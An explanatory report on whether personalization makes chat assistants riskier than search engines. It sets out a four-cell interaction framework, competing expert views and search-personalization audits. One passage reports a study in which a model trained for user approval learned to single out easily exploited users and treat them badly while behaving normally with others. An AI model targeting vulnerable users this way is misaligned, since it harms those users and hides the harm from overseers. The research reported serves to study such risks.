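# How much personalization in conversational AI amplifies risk relative to search engines

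## What personalization is, and how to compare chat with search

Personalization means changing a system's output based on information it holds or infers about the user. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) traces it in web search to 2004, when Google introduced a personalized version of its search engine. By 2009 Google was adjusting results for everybody, including people without an account. Personalization came much later to chat assistants, which are products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that use a large language model to answer in written conversation. ChatGPT got its first memory feature, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, in April 2024.

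People began to worry about personalization early on. During the Egyptian revolution of 2011, the activist Eli Pariser showed that some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies. He called the danger the "filter bubble", a term for the hypothesis that personalization hides information that does not fit a person's profile.

Chat assistants have revived that worry, probably because people tell them more than they type into a search box and the assistant composes the answer itself. But chat also differs from search in ways that don't depend on user data. An assistant gives one answer instead of ten links, and it keeps the conversation going. Chat could therefore be much riskier than search even if personalization contributed almost nothing to the difference.

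### How three kinds of system adapt to a person

A search engine finds pages that other people have already written and ranks them for a query. It uses user data mostly in the ranking. Google says that personalization sometimes puts the results it expects a person to like best first, and sometimes moves whole blocks, so that someone who usually watches videos sees videos above websites. Some results pages do not change at all.

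A recommendation feed selects posts, videos or products without a query, by predicting what a given user will engage with. YouTube compares a person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers and suggests what those viewers watched; for its homepage it relies mainly on watch history. The social network X published its feed code in early 2026. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the system ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement, based on the user's past likes, replies and shares. Feeds depend heavily on user data. When a YouTube user has watch history off and no significant past viewing, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommendations.

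A chat assistant writes new text based on whatever is in its input, and a product with memory adds notes about the user to that input alongside the question. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, point out that the model was not trained on the user's details. The tailoring happens when the model answers. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 announcement of a new memory system, gives the example of someone asking what to buy to get automatic flash exposure for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long checklist covering several camera systems and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it starts from the user's own camera, housing and flashes and recommends one trigger by part number.

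So personalization can affect more in chat than in search. It can change which page a search engine ranks first, but it can change any sentence of a chatbot's answer, including which facts it includes, what it advises and its tone. How much this happens in practice has to be measured.

Chat and search products are also merging. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists "personalized AI responses" among the things a search may return, such as physics explained with a tennis example for a user who follows tennis. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant may use remembered details to write its own web searches. A meaningful comparison therefore has to define "search" as the ranked list of existing pages and count an AI-written answer at the top of a results page as chat, whichever company serves it.

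### Stored data and the wording of the question

Two people can get different answers without any profiling because they asked different questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people wrote their own search terms, the slant of the terms weakly followed their prior beliefs. Leung and Urminsky also randomly assigned participants to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions were 1.39 standard deviations apart, each in the direction of its assigned phrase. In a separate experiment, participants read a ChatGPT answer to one of the two phrases, and the gap was 0.50 standard deviations, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

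Those gaps arose without any stored user data, but they look much like a filter bubble, with believers and sceptics each reading answers that match what they already thought. An observer who collected answers from real users, each asking in their own words, would find that the answers varied with the users' beliefs and could easily mistake this for personalization.

Wording and user data are harder to tell apart when one question follows another. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, and got results for the chain in Hawaii as well as the Boston shop. They named this the carry-over effect and treated it as noise to keep out of their measurements. Google similarly classes recent searches as current context, along with location, language and device type, and still uses them when personalized recommendations are off.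 The equivalent in a chat assistant is everything the user has typed since the conversation began. A workable rule is to count the present session as wording, and anything from before it or from elsewhere in the account as user data.

A drawback of the rule is that it treats adaptation within a single conversation as part of the chat format, even though a person may reveal a great deal in one long conversation and the model can adapt to all of it. Anyone who calls that adaptation personalization will get a larger personalization figure from the same evidence.

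### Individualized harm and targeted manipulation

Individualized harm is harm caused by fitting an output to one person's history, beliefs or vulnerabilities. Suppose a woman has complained about her sister to an assistant for months. When she asks whether to skip the sister's wedding, the assistant has those complaints in its input but nothing from the sister's side, and it supports staying away. She stays away and regrets it, though nobody meant any harm. Without the complaints, the same model might have asked what had happened between them.

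Targeted manipulation is the use of knowledge about a person to steer them toward someone else's goal in a way they would not endorse. For example, a shopping assistant that earns commission and has a record of a man's recent redundancy might exploit his fear of being left behind by presenting an expensive training course as his last chance to stay employable.

The second case is manipulation rather than salesmanship because of how it influences the person. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define rational persuasion as influence with open goals that offers facts and reasons a person can weigh, and manipulation as influence that gets around the person's capacity to reason. They count the attempt as a harm even if it fails, and any damaging change in belief or behaviour as a further harm. Manipulation does not require a profile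 of the person, since a false countdown timer on a booking page works on strangers. The taxonomy of emotional manipulation in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists targeting and personalization as a separate feature from hidden aims and the exploitation of weaknesses.

A model can also learn to target vulnerable people without anyone intending it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small model to earn approval from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were easy to exploit. The model learned to identify those users from cues about their character and treat them badly, while behaving normally with the rest.

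An answer that isn't tailored to the person can also cause harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had another AI model rate its safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with the user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the scores for the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater saw the profile. These scores are a model's judgements of risk rather than observed injuries. Still, they make it plausible that an assistant with the relevant facts in memory would sometimes do less harm than one without them, so any fair method has to allow for the possibility that personalization reduces harm.

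### The four-cell comparison

We can measure the rate of one kind of harm in four situations, for comparable people doing comparable things. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented harms per 10,000 users | Without user data | With user data |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | S0 = 1.0 | S1 = 1.1 |
| Chat assistant | C0 = 3.0 | C1 = 3.5 |

S0 is generic search, S1 personalized search, C0 chat without user data and C1 chat with it. The gap most people have in mind when they compare the products is C1 − S1, both as ordinarily used. It splits in two:

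C1 − S1 = (C0 − S0) + [(C1 − C0) − (S1 − S0)]

When the brackets on the right are removed, C0 and S0 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave C1 − S1. The equation holds for any four numbers, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the harm comes about.

The first term, C0 − S0, is the format effect, which is the difference between a chat assistant and a search engine when neither has information about the user. The second term, (C1 − C0) − (S1 − S0), is the personalization effect in chat minus the personalization effect in search. It measures the amount that personalization adds in chat beyond what it adds in search.

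With the invented rates, the gap between chat and search is 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4 per 10,000. The format effect is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, so five sixths of the gap would remain without personalization in either chat or search. Personalization adds 0.5 in chat and 0.1 in search, which makes the second term 0.4. For a regulator who wants to know what switching off an assistant's memory would achieve, the relevant figure is the full 0.5, the drop from C1 to C0.

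Medical statisticians have long used the second term. In a factorial trial, some patients get treatment A, some get B, some get both and some get neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) defines the additive interaction in such a trial as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where each p is the event rate in one group. If chat replaces treatment A and user data replaces treatment B, this formula is the bracket above. Epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast.

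Walter and Belo also warn that two factors that do not interact on one scale of measurement do interact on another, which applies here. In the invented example, personalization raises the rate in search by 10%, from 1.0 to 1.1. If it also raised the rate in chat by exactly 10%, C1 would be 3.3 and the second term would be 0.2. So half of the 0.4 comes from applying the same proportional increase to a higher starting rate. With those numbers, it would be correct to say both that personalization is no more potent in chat than in search and that it does more damage there. Subtraction counts the extra people harmed, which is usually what we want to know about risk, but anyone who claims that personalization "amplifies" risk should specify the scale.

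### Why a raw comparison cannot answer the question

A study that compares ordinary ChatGPT with ordinary Google measures only C1 − S1, so it can't isolate the effect of personalization. In the invented example, that gap is 2.4. If C0, which the study doesn't measure, were 1.2 instead of 3.0, the gap would still be 2.4, but the format effect would shrink to 0.2 and the second term would grow to 2.2. Switching off memory would then prevent 2.3 harms per 10,000 users instead of 0.5. Chat can also come out worse than search when memory protects people. If C0 were 3.0 and C1 were 2.6, chat would still be worse by 1.5, even though personalization made it safer.

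Changes over time can also be mistaken for effects of personalization. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to five days of relationship advice from a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, a model with a summary of a survey they had filled in, or a model with no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot over time, at much the same rate in all three groups. Someone looking only at the memory group would have attributed this to memory. People in that group also reported less willingness to follow the advice after the first session, before there was anything to remember. The researchers suspect this was because the group's model had been instructed to personalize from the start. A clean C1 − C0 comparison therefore keeps the instructions the same and changes only the data.

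Ordinary usage figures are also hard to compare because people choose which tool to use, and those who bring a breakup to a chatbot may differ from those who search for divorce lawyers. People also spend different amounts of time with each tool. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic with a purpose-built search engine or a purpose-built chatbot, which is close to a pure test of C0 against S0. The two groups reasoned equally well and learned a similar number of new arguments, averaging 2.58 with search and 2.77 with chat. But chat users spent 479 seconds on the task, while search users spent 329. If harm builds up with exposure, comparing the two products by harm per user will give a different result from comparing them by harm per minute.

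Anyone can approximate some of these cells. Google's "Try without" link moves a single search from S1 to near S0. ChatGPT's temporary chat has an "Unpersonalized" option that approximates C0, though OpenAI may still use some safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations. In both cases, a difference between two answers is weak evidence of personalization by itself. Hannák and colleagues had to rule out index updates, differences between data centres, location and the search companies' own experiments before they could attribute 11.7% of Google results to personalization.

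That figure counts changed results, not harms. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) has the same limitation. In this audit, AI agents cited sources that matched a user's preferences or party, and the paper places such agents nearer to personalized social media than to traditional search. This is good evidence that user data changes the output of these systems, but it leaves open whether anyone is worse off. None of these studies measured all four cells on one outcome. Estimates of the second term therefore have to combine results from separate studies, even though results can't be subtracted when one is a percentage of altered links and the other is a score for closeness.

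## Four views on how much chat personalization adds to risk

No study measures all four cells on one outcome, so people estimate the missing ones by argument. They disagree most about C1 − C0, the change in harm when a chat assistant gets information about its user. One group expects it to be close to zero because they think an earlier alarm about personalization proved largely unfounded. A second expects it to be large because they think an assistant that knows its user is fundamentally different from earlier technology. A third also expects it to be near zero but considers chat dangerous for other reasons. A fourth expects it to be negative, with user data preventing more harm than it causes.

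### The filter bubble scare again

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to a "Daily Me", an online newspaper built around one person's interests. In 2011 Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* described much the same thing as a threat. In an interview with The Marginalian, Pariser traced his interest to a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalized for everyone. He had assumed that everybody saw the same results, so he compared his own with a friend's and found them almost entirely different. His book opens with two other friends who searched for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They had similar backgrounds and politics, but one got links about the spill and the other got nothing about it except an advertisement from BP.

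Pariser argued that websites earn money from clicks, so their filters favour whatever a person is likely to click on. People click on gossip more readily than on news of a distant war, even one their own country is fighting, so a filter that follows their clicks will drop things they need to know. Because the filter is invisible, they can't tell what is missing. In a New York Times article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, he called this fairly harmless for shopping but objected to it in politics, because democracy needs citizens who engage with more than one viewpoint.

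The media researcher Axel Bruns, of Queensland University of Technology, retells the BP story in *Filter bubble* (2019) to show how weak the basis for the filter bubble idea was. Pariser never defined the term precisely, so each research team used its own definition, and a team that found bubbles may have been looking for something different from a team that found none. Researchers who compared search results across users found large overlaps, and Bruns concluded that the idea "has deflated" for search.

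Bruns also thinks the fear seemed plausible because Pariser and Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar behind the related term "echo chamber", are deeply engaged in politics and mistook their own experience for everyone's. Most people go online for many things besides politics. A typical Facebook user's contacts include relatives, colleagues and old schoolfriends, so an algorithm would have difficulty identifying which of them are political allies. On his website, snurb.info, Bruns calls filter bubbles an "unfounded moral panic" that makes technology a scapegoat for a problem people created.

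Felix Simon and Sacha Altay see a similar overreaction to generative AI. Commentators had warned that it would produce a wave of effective misinformation during the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that the predicted effects never came and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The main reason, they write in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, is that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool.

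Applied to chat, the argument is that twice in fifteen years people have reasoned from how a new information technology works to what it must do to society, and expected much larger effects than researchers later found. People who worry about assistants with memory are reasoning the same way, and they too rely on striking individual stories. Someone who finds this argument convincing should predict that two people who ask an assistant the same question will get much the same answer, and that switching memory off will change little. They should also expect the exceptions to be people who sought out extreme material, since Bruns thinks filter bubbles exist, if at all, only at the extremes of politics.

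But Bruns was writing three years before ChatGPT came out, and Simon and Altay write about elections, so applying their findings to chat memory is a risky extrapolation. First, the search studies asked whether people with different politics see different news. They would miss a harm such as an assistant talking a man into leaving his wife, which can happen even if he reads varied news. Second, two people's answers can differ more when an assistant writes them than when a search engine ranks a shared set of pages. The track record is a good reason to insist on measuring the effects of chat personalization, but it can't replace those measurements.

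### A difference in kind

Pariser has given up part of his original thesis. He told The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021) that he had thought too much about content and too little about relationships. He no longer believed that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. That person would more likely see the most inflammatory items and think even less of its viewers. He now thought that people are drawn in by a community they fall into, and that platforms help decide which one. When asked whether the filter bubble had turned out worse than he expected, he said it was "about as bad as I thought."

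That revised account implies that a chat assistant should be less dangerous than a feed, since the assistant doesn't introduce anyone to a community, but New_ Public, the organisation Pariser co-directs, has concluded the opposite. Its 2026 report *After the Feed*, quoted in *AI may be the new gatekeepers*, describes the chat window as "an interface built for an audience of one". Johnson interviewed New_ Public's managing director, Angelica Quicksey, in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*, and she fears that everyone will end up in an information world they share with nobody. Johnson points out that the old filter bubble at least had other people in it. Even a partisan Facebook group has members who can compare notes or argue, so in this respect chat is more extreme than anything Pariser described in 2011.

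Miranda Bogen makes the fullest case that memory is what matters. She directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, and used to work on AI policy at Meta. In her essay *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she concedes that AI may not be social media but thinks memory could make its impact "even more far-reaching", especially once assistants can act on a user's behalf.

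Her reasoning starts from how people keep parts of their lives separate, telling a doctor one thing, an employer another and a bank a third. If someone uses one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget, the assistant can draw on all of that information when they ask which career would suit them, or when it negotiates with a life insurer for them. The user made no mistake in sharing any one piece of information, but never agreed to have it all combined.

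*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) gives a subtler example. A disabled user asks for explanations in plain language and gets them, which is an improvement. The system then treats the request as a sign of low ability and suggests less ambitious jobs. The user would see an ordinary list of jobs, with no sign that other people get a different one.

Bogen also thinks that companies will pursue personalization whatever the risks. Large language models are fairly interchangeable, so a customer can leave when a competitor releases a better one, but an assistant that has learned a lot about its user is harder to leave. Sampson and Bogen doubt that subscriptions remove the incentive, because a company that depends on renewals also gains by making its product hard to give up.

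Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors at Oxford saw much of this coming. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, wrote before ChatGPT had any memory that there might one day be as many versions of it as users. In a follow-up, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), they give a compact mathematical description of what changes. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next word, and the probability of each candidate depends on the words so far:

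p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

In a personalized model the probability also depends on the user, Uᵢ:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Since the user appears in the formula for every word, a reader can't pick out the part that was tailored.

Kirk and her co-authors warn that personalized models could be "the worst of both these worlds", combining the sycophancy of language models with the feedback loop of recommendation feeds. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or mirror their views. The feedback loop arises because people can only react to what the system has already shown them, so their early preferences shape what they are shown later. For example, a person who leans slightly towards distrusting doctors might get a sympathetic answer and approve of it. The model, already prone to agreeing, would then also have a record of what this person likes to hear.

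They also think that the harms are hard to separate from the benefits, because the two often have the same cause. People may come to depend on a model that is especially useful to them. If it seems to understand them, they may grow attached to it and confide more, which gives it more information to use. For this reason they propose limits on personalization at three levels, set by governments, then companies, then users. Bertie Vidgen, a co-author, told the Oxford Internet Institute that personalized models seem an obvious win, "but that's true only up to a point". Their list of risks covers what could go wrong, but they deliberately did not rank the items by probability or severity, so its length doesn't indicate how much harm to expect.

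Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, describe a chat assistant as an "active stakeholder" in the conversation, which can craft arguments and frame choices for the particular person it is answering. Older platforms, such as search engines and feeds, mediate between people who make content and people who consume it. They also guess at interests from clicks and likes, while ChatGPT's memory is built from what people say about themselves. One example they give is a note that a user is afraid of failure, particularly in big career decisions.

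This view rests on four features of assistants: people confide in them, they remember users, they write the content themselves, and nobody else sees their answers. Only remembering depends on user data from outside the session. People also confide in assistants with no memory, and those assistants still write their own answers in private. So three of the four features belong to the format effect unless user data makes them worse, and this view depends on user data doing so. According to Bogen and Kirk's group, an answer the assistant writes itself is more dangerous when it can be fitted to years of confidences, and a private answer is more dangerous when no other user gets the same one. In terms of the four cells, they expect personalization to add more harm in chat than in search.

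If they are right, users with longer and more intimate histories should be harmed more. Safety tests should also miss this harm, because companies usually test models without anyone's accumulated data. Bogen makes this point about testing and adds that outside researchers, who already had trouble studying personalized search and feeds, will find private conversations even harder to study. She may well be right, but if outsiders can't see the harm, a lack of reports is weak evidence against it, which makes her side's view hard to refute. In the fairest tests, users donate their own records or researchers control what the model remembers.

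### The conversation matters more than the profile

Others agree that chat is riskier than older media but doubt that user data has much to do with it. The best-known evidence comes from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran large experiments on political persuasion with the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that personalization had consistently small effects. Training a model further and instructing it to use facts and evidence both had larger effects.

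The proposed mechanism is that a chatbot can produce many checkable claims in a few minutes and aim them at whatever objection the person has just raised. It doesn't need to know the person's age, job or history to do this. *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an article on the journalism site Transformer, describes this as unsurprising, since people are easier to persuade with strong arguments.

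The same mechanism can cause harm without a user profile. Hackenburg's team found that the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI suggests that a model pushed to make more claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. A company that trained its assistant to be persuasive could therefore mislead users the assistant knows nothing about.

Repeated use is the other part of the explanation. In the five-day advice experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that perceived competence and usefulness, like closeness, depended more on exposure than on personalization. Their findings don't fully support this view, however, because participants with personalized models sought advice and shared information differently.

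If this view is right, the chat format should have a large effect on risk, and switching off memory should make little difference. A regulator who believed it would worry about how companies train their models and how long people spend talking to the models, and would expect a ban on memory to achieve little. The comparison with search is an inference, since neither experiment included a search engine.

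Defenders of the second view can fairly reply that Hackenburg's experiments tailored messages using limited personal data. Akbulut and colleagues describe the tailoring as based on demographic details or on a person's initial attitude to the issue, which is roughly what a campaign could buy from a data broker or learn from a short questionnaire. A year of conversations about a marriage reveals much more, so a small effect in those experiments doesn't rule out a large effect from tailoring based on such conversations.

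Another problem is that memory may be one cause of repeated use. Bogen argues that companies want memory because it keeps people coming back. Akbulut and colleagues paid everyone to return each day and excluded those who missed a session. This is a sensible way to isolate what memory does within a fixed amount of use, but it hides any effect memory has on how much people choose to use the assistant. If memory makes people talk to it for twice as long, some of the harm attributed to exposure is due to personalization.

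The dispute is partly about definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, observes that all language models are personalized in the sense that they respond to a user's individual prompts. By that definition, a chatbot that answers someone's objection is already personalizing, and the third view differs from the second only if the current session counts as wording. The forum's distinction between personalization and "personality", a system's human-like manner, is more useful here, because a warm, agreeable manner could lead someone to trust bad advice even if every user gets the same manner.

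### Knowing the user as a safeguard

Technology companies present memory mainly as a convenience. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2026) quotes OpenAI's slogan "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes" and Google's assurance that Gemini "understands you". Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* announces a feature that lets the AI part of its search engine draw on a subscriber's Gmail and photos. For example, someone who needs a coat for a trip gets suggestions for a windproof one without having to explain their plans, because a flight confirmation shows that they are going to Chicago in March.

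The more serious argument behind the shopping examples is that good advice depends on circumstances, and people often leave out the one that matters because they don't know it matters. If a man with kidney disease asks whether ibuprofen is good for back pain, a general answer might say yes and list kidney problems among the cautions. An assistant that remembered his condition could begin by warning him that the drug may damage his kidneys further. Despite their worries, Kirk and her co-authors make the same point about other fields, where a model could consider a person's tolerance for financial risk or the law where they live.

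Kempermann and colleagues recorded lower safety scores for vulnerable users, which supports the premise. OpenAI's exception for high-risk situations in unpersonalized chats follows the same logic.

A related argument is that an assistant without user data isn't neutral. Kirk and her co-authors point out that companies have typically shaped their models with ratings from fewer than a hundred people, which they call "the tyranny of the crowdworker". They cite an earlier system that described mostly Western weddings when asked what a wedding looks like. A generic answer therefore suits some people much better than others, and those it fits badly have the most to gain from personalization. Sampson and Bogen similarly think tailored help could be especially valuable to people who can't easily get support elsewhere.

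Some defenders also argue that personalization gives users more freedom. ITIF, a Washington think tank, makes that case in the title of *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026). Kirk and her co-authors see some merit in the argument, since a user who can set how a model behaves has more control than one who must accept the company's defaults. They add that this depends on how power is divided between the user and the algorithm. ITIF also describes wearable devices that can continuously record what their owners see and hear so that an assistant can remember it. Such devices would collect data about many people who did not choose to use them.

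On this view, C1 should be lower than C0, at least for health, money and other matters where a mistake can do serious harm. The benefit should be largest for vulnerable people, and switching memory off should make them less safe. Bogen's side expects the reverse for some of the same users.

The weak point is the assumption that an assistant with a person's details will use them well. It might still give the generic answer, or a more flattering one. Google warns that its feature may connect unrelated topics or misread the context. Kirk and her co-authors note that fitting a model to someone's preferences does not necessarily produce results the person would endorse on reflection.

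The safety argument also justifies only some of the data that companies collect. To warn the man about ibuprofen, the assistant needs one line about his kidneys, not his quarrels with his brother or his holiday photos. Sampson and Bogen suggest controls that tie information to a purpose, so that a health condition could inform answers about symptoms without affecting advertisements or unrelated conversations. If such controls worked, a company could keep most of the safety benefit while giving up much of the profile that worries proponents of the second view.

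The second and fourth views can therefore both be right about different harms. The same memory might keep a chatbot from making a dangerous drug recommendation in one conversation and lead it to encourage a family feud in another, and an average of the two effects would describe neither. But the views make incompatible predictions about particular outcomes, and those predictions depend on seven questions of fact.

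1. **How much do search results differ from one user to another?** The sceptics' case begins with the claim that they differ little. If so, personalization in search can't be doing much harm. But that also sets a low bar, and chat could pass it with a modest effect.

2. **How much do recommendation feeds shape what individuals see?** Bogen's warning is largely an analogy with feeds, and it loses force if they have changed people less than she believes.

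3. **What do chat assistants remember about their users?** Both the fear of memory and the hope for it assume that assistants store personal facts and get them right. If most entries concerned file formats and favourite recipes, neither would have much to work with.

4. **How much do chat answers differ from one user to another?** Sceptics need the difference to be small when the wording stays the same. A large difference would fit Bogen's view and the companies' equally well, because answers have to change before they can become either worse or better.

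5. **Does memory make harm to individual users more likely?** This is where Bogen's side and the defenders of memory predict opposite signs. A near-zero result would favour the other two views, provided that the study ran long enough and used realistic histories.

6. **Does tailoring make an AI more persuasive?** Hackenburg's findings suggest that it adds little. The open issue is whether that holds for richer data and for decisions more personal than a political opinion.

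7. **Who could use a profile to steer the person it describes?** An assistant might use its memory harmlessly today and still leave behind a detailed record that its owner, an advertiser or a thief could use differently later. Experiments on current products can't detect that risk, so it could remain even if the sceptics are right about everything measured so far.

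## How much search results differ from one user to another

Two people who type the same words into Google at the same moment usually get most of the same links. The searcher's location explains the differences much more often than their opinions do. Researchers have established this through audits, which test a deployed system from outside by comparing its outputs. The audits' findings are broadly consistent, but their estimates of how much results differ vary considerably, mainly because only some audits removed variation unrelated to the user.

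### How an audit separates personalization from noise

Two people who run the same search can see different results even without personalization, because of index updates, differences between data centres and Google's own experiments. Auditors call this variation noise, and they need to measure it before they can say anything about personalization. Comparing two people's screens, as Pariser did with his friends, does not show how much of the difference is noise.

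Hannák and colleagues worked out a procedure for this in 2012 and 2013, and later audits borrowed much of it:

1. All the accounts send the same query at the same moment, so that changes in the index affect them equally.
2. All the queries go to the same data centre. Unless the researchers are testing location, the queries also come from neighbouring internet addresses.
3. Each account waits eleven minutes before its next query, because the carry-over effect lasts about ten.
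4. One account is an exact duplicate of another. The two should get the same page, so any difference between them is noise.

The researchers then need to score how different two pages are. The Jaccard index is the number of links that appear on both pages divided by the number of distinct links on the two pages together. It is 1 if the pages have the same links and 0 if they have none in common. Since it ignores the order of the links, auditors usually add a second measure, such as edit distance or Kendall's tau. Edit distance is the number of additions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of links are in the same order on both pages.

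Here is an invented example with three pages of ten links, where each letter stands for a link. The two control accounts are identical and have no history.

| Account | Links, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| User | A B C D E F G H I J |
| Control 1 | A C B D E F G H K L |
| Control 2 | A C B D E F G H K M |

The user's page and Control 1's share eight links (A to H) out of twelve distinct ones, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. Turning the user's page into Control 1's takes one swap (B and C), two deletions (I and J) and two additions (K and L), so the edit distance is 5.

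The two controls share nine of the eleven distinct links on their pages, so their Jaccard index is 0.82. Their edit distance is 2, because turning one page into the other means deleting L and inserting M. This is the noise baseline. Subtracting it from the edit distance between the user's page and Control 1's leaves 3 edits that noise does not explain. The user's page has two links that Control 1's lacks, but the controls also differ from each other by one link, so personalization accounts for one link in ten.

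With a single search, that could easily be due to chance, so auditors average over many searches. Even then, they learn how many links changed because of the user, but not which ones. The example also shows that the Jaccard index can make a small difference look large. Changing two links out of ten lowers it to 0.67, because each replacement removes a shared link and adds a new distinct one.

### Which facts about a user change the results

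Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant opened a web page that ran 80 searches from their own logged-in browser, while two fresh accounts ran the same searches at the same time. The researchers measured how often a participant's result at a given rank differed from a fresh account's, and subtracted how often the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. This left 11.7% for Google, or a little over one link on a page of ten, and 15.8% for Bing.

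The Google queries whose results varied most included shop names, such as "gap" and "home depot", but also "greece" and "human rights". Results for medical questions such as "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers examined the most personalized pages by hand and found that most of the differences on Google came from location, with participants getting different branches of the same shop.

This is odd, because every participant's searches reached Google from the same internet address, that of the researchers' server. Google presumably knew where people lived from their accounts or cookies. A remembered home town is user data, unlike a phone's position at the moment of a search, which is only context. So some of the 11.7% is real personalization, but of a kind few people would worry about.

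To find out which other facts mattered, the team created accounts that differed in only one respect and had each run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Age, gender and choice of browser made no measurable difference. Neither did giving accounts the search and browsing habits of particular groups, such as people earning over $150,000 a year. Logging in to Google left the links the same but changed the order of two of them on average. Searching from a different American state replaced less than one link per page on average (an average Jaccard index of 0.91).

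They also tested directly for a filter bubble. Ten accounts on each search engine had a favourite news site, such as Fox News, searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on that site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. After 30 days, neither Google nor Bing ranked the favourite sites any higher for these accounts than for one that never clicked on anything.

The top results also changed the least. In the experiments where personalization occurred, the first result on Google differed in 5% of cases, compared with 33% for the seventh. When a new link reached first place, it had usually moved up from second. People click on the first few links far more than on the rest, so personalization mostly changed the results they were less likely to click.

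These figures probably understate the effect. The participants' Google searches had to be sent over an unencrypted connection, for which Google turned off some kinds of personalization. The artificial accounts were also only a month old, while a real one may hold years of searches. Hannák and colleagues say that their method can detect personalization but cannot prove its absence.

Location was the clearest influence they found, so some of the same researchers examined it separately. In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues sent false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google so that searches seemed to come from 59 places, ranging from neighbouring voting districts in Ohio to different states. They were concerned that location might stand in for race, income or political affiliation, in which case tailoring results to location would indirectly tailor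 them to users' politics.

For local queries such as "airport" or "school", between 18% and 34% of the results depended on location, and the differences grew with distance. But for politicians' names and controversial topics such as abortion, results from different locations differed barely more than results from duplicate searches. Even two identical local searches from the same place at the same moment often produced substantially different pages. Two people comparing their phones would almost certainly have mistaken those differences for personalization.

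Poor controls can greatly inflate estimates of personalization. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes a study of academic searches in which only 53% of results appeared both in ordinary search and in a version meant to be free of personalization. But the researchers produced the impersonal version using Startpage, a privacy service, and Tor, which hides a user's location by relaying traffic through other computers, often abroad. Much of the gap could therefore come from searching from different countries.

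### Political searches

Politics was the most personalized category in the experiments by Hannák and colleagues, and most later audits concentrate on it.

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, recruited 187 Americans in the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. An extension in each person's browser ran every search simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window, which withholds the user's cookies and login. Both windows used the same computer in the same place, so location did not affect the comparison. The searches included "Donald Trump", "republican" and "China", and the longer queries Google suggested for each.

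The researchers scored the pages with rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to differences near the top. Personalization was "relatively low", and 19.3% higher for people who were logged in to Google. That figure is the relative increase in a small score, not the share of links that changed. Over the whole period, Democrats and Republicans received similar amounts of personalization. People with only a weak opinion of Trump, for or against, received the most. The researchers note that experiments have found such people the easiest to influence with biased rankings.

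Robertson and colleagues did not run a duplicate of each window, so their scores include noise. This may explain why the scores were 37.6% higher on 20 January than on 17 February. Google may have personalized more on a day of intense news coverage, but its index was probably also changing faster, and without duplicates there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

A much larger German study, *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), analysed results pages from more than 1,500 volunteers. In the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017, the volunteers' browsers automatically searched Google for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. On average, two volunteers' results for the same politician had between 7.2 and 8.1 of about nine links in common.

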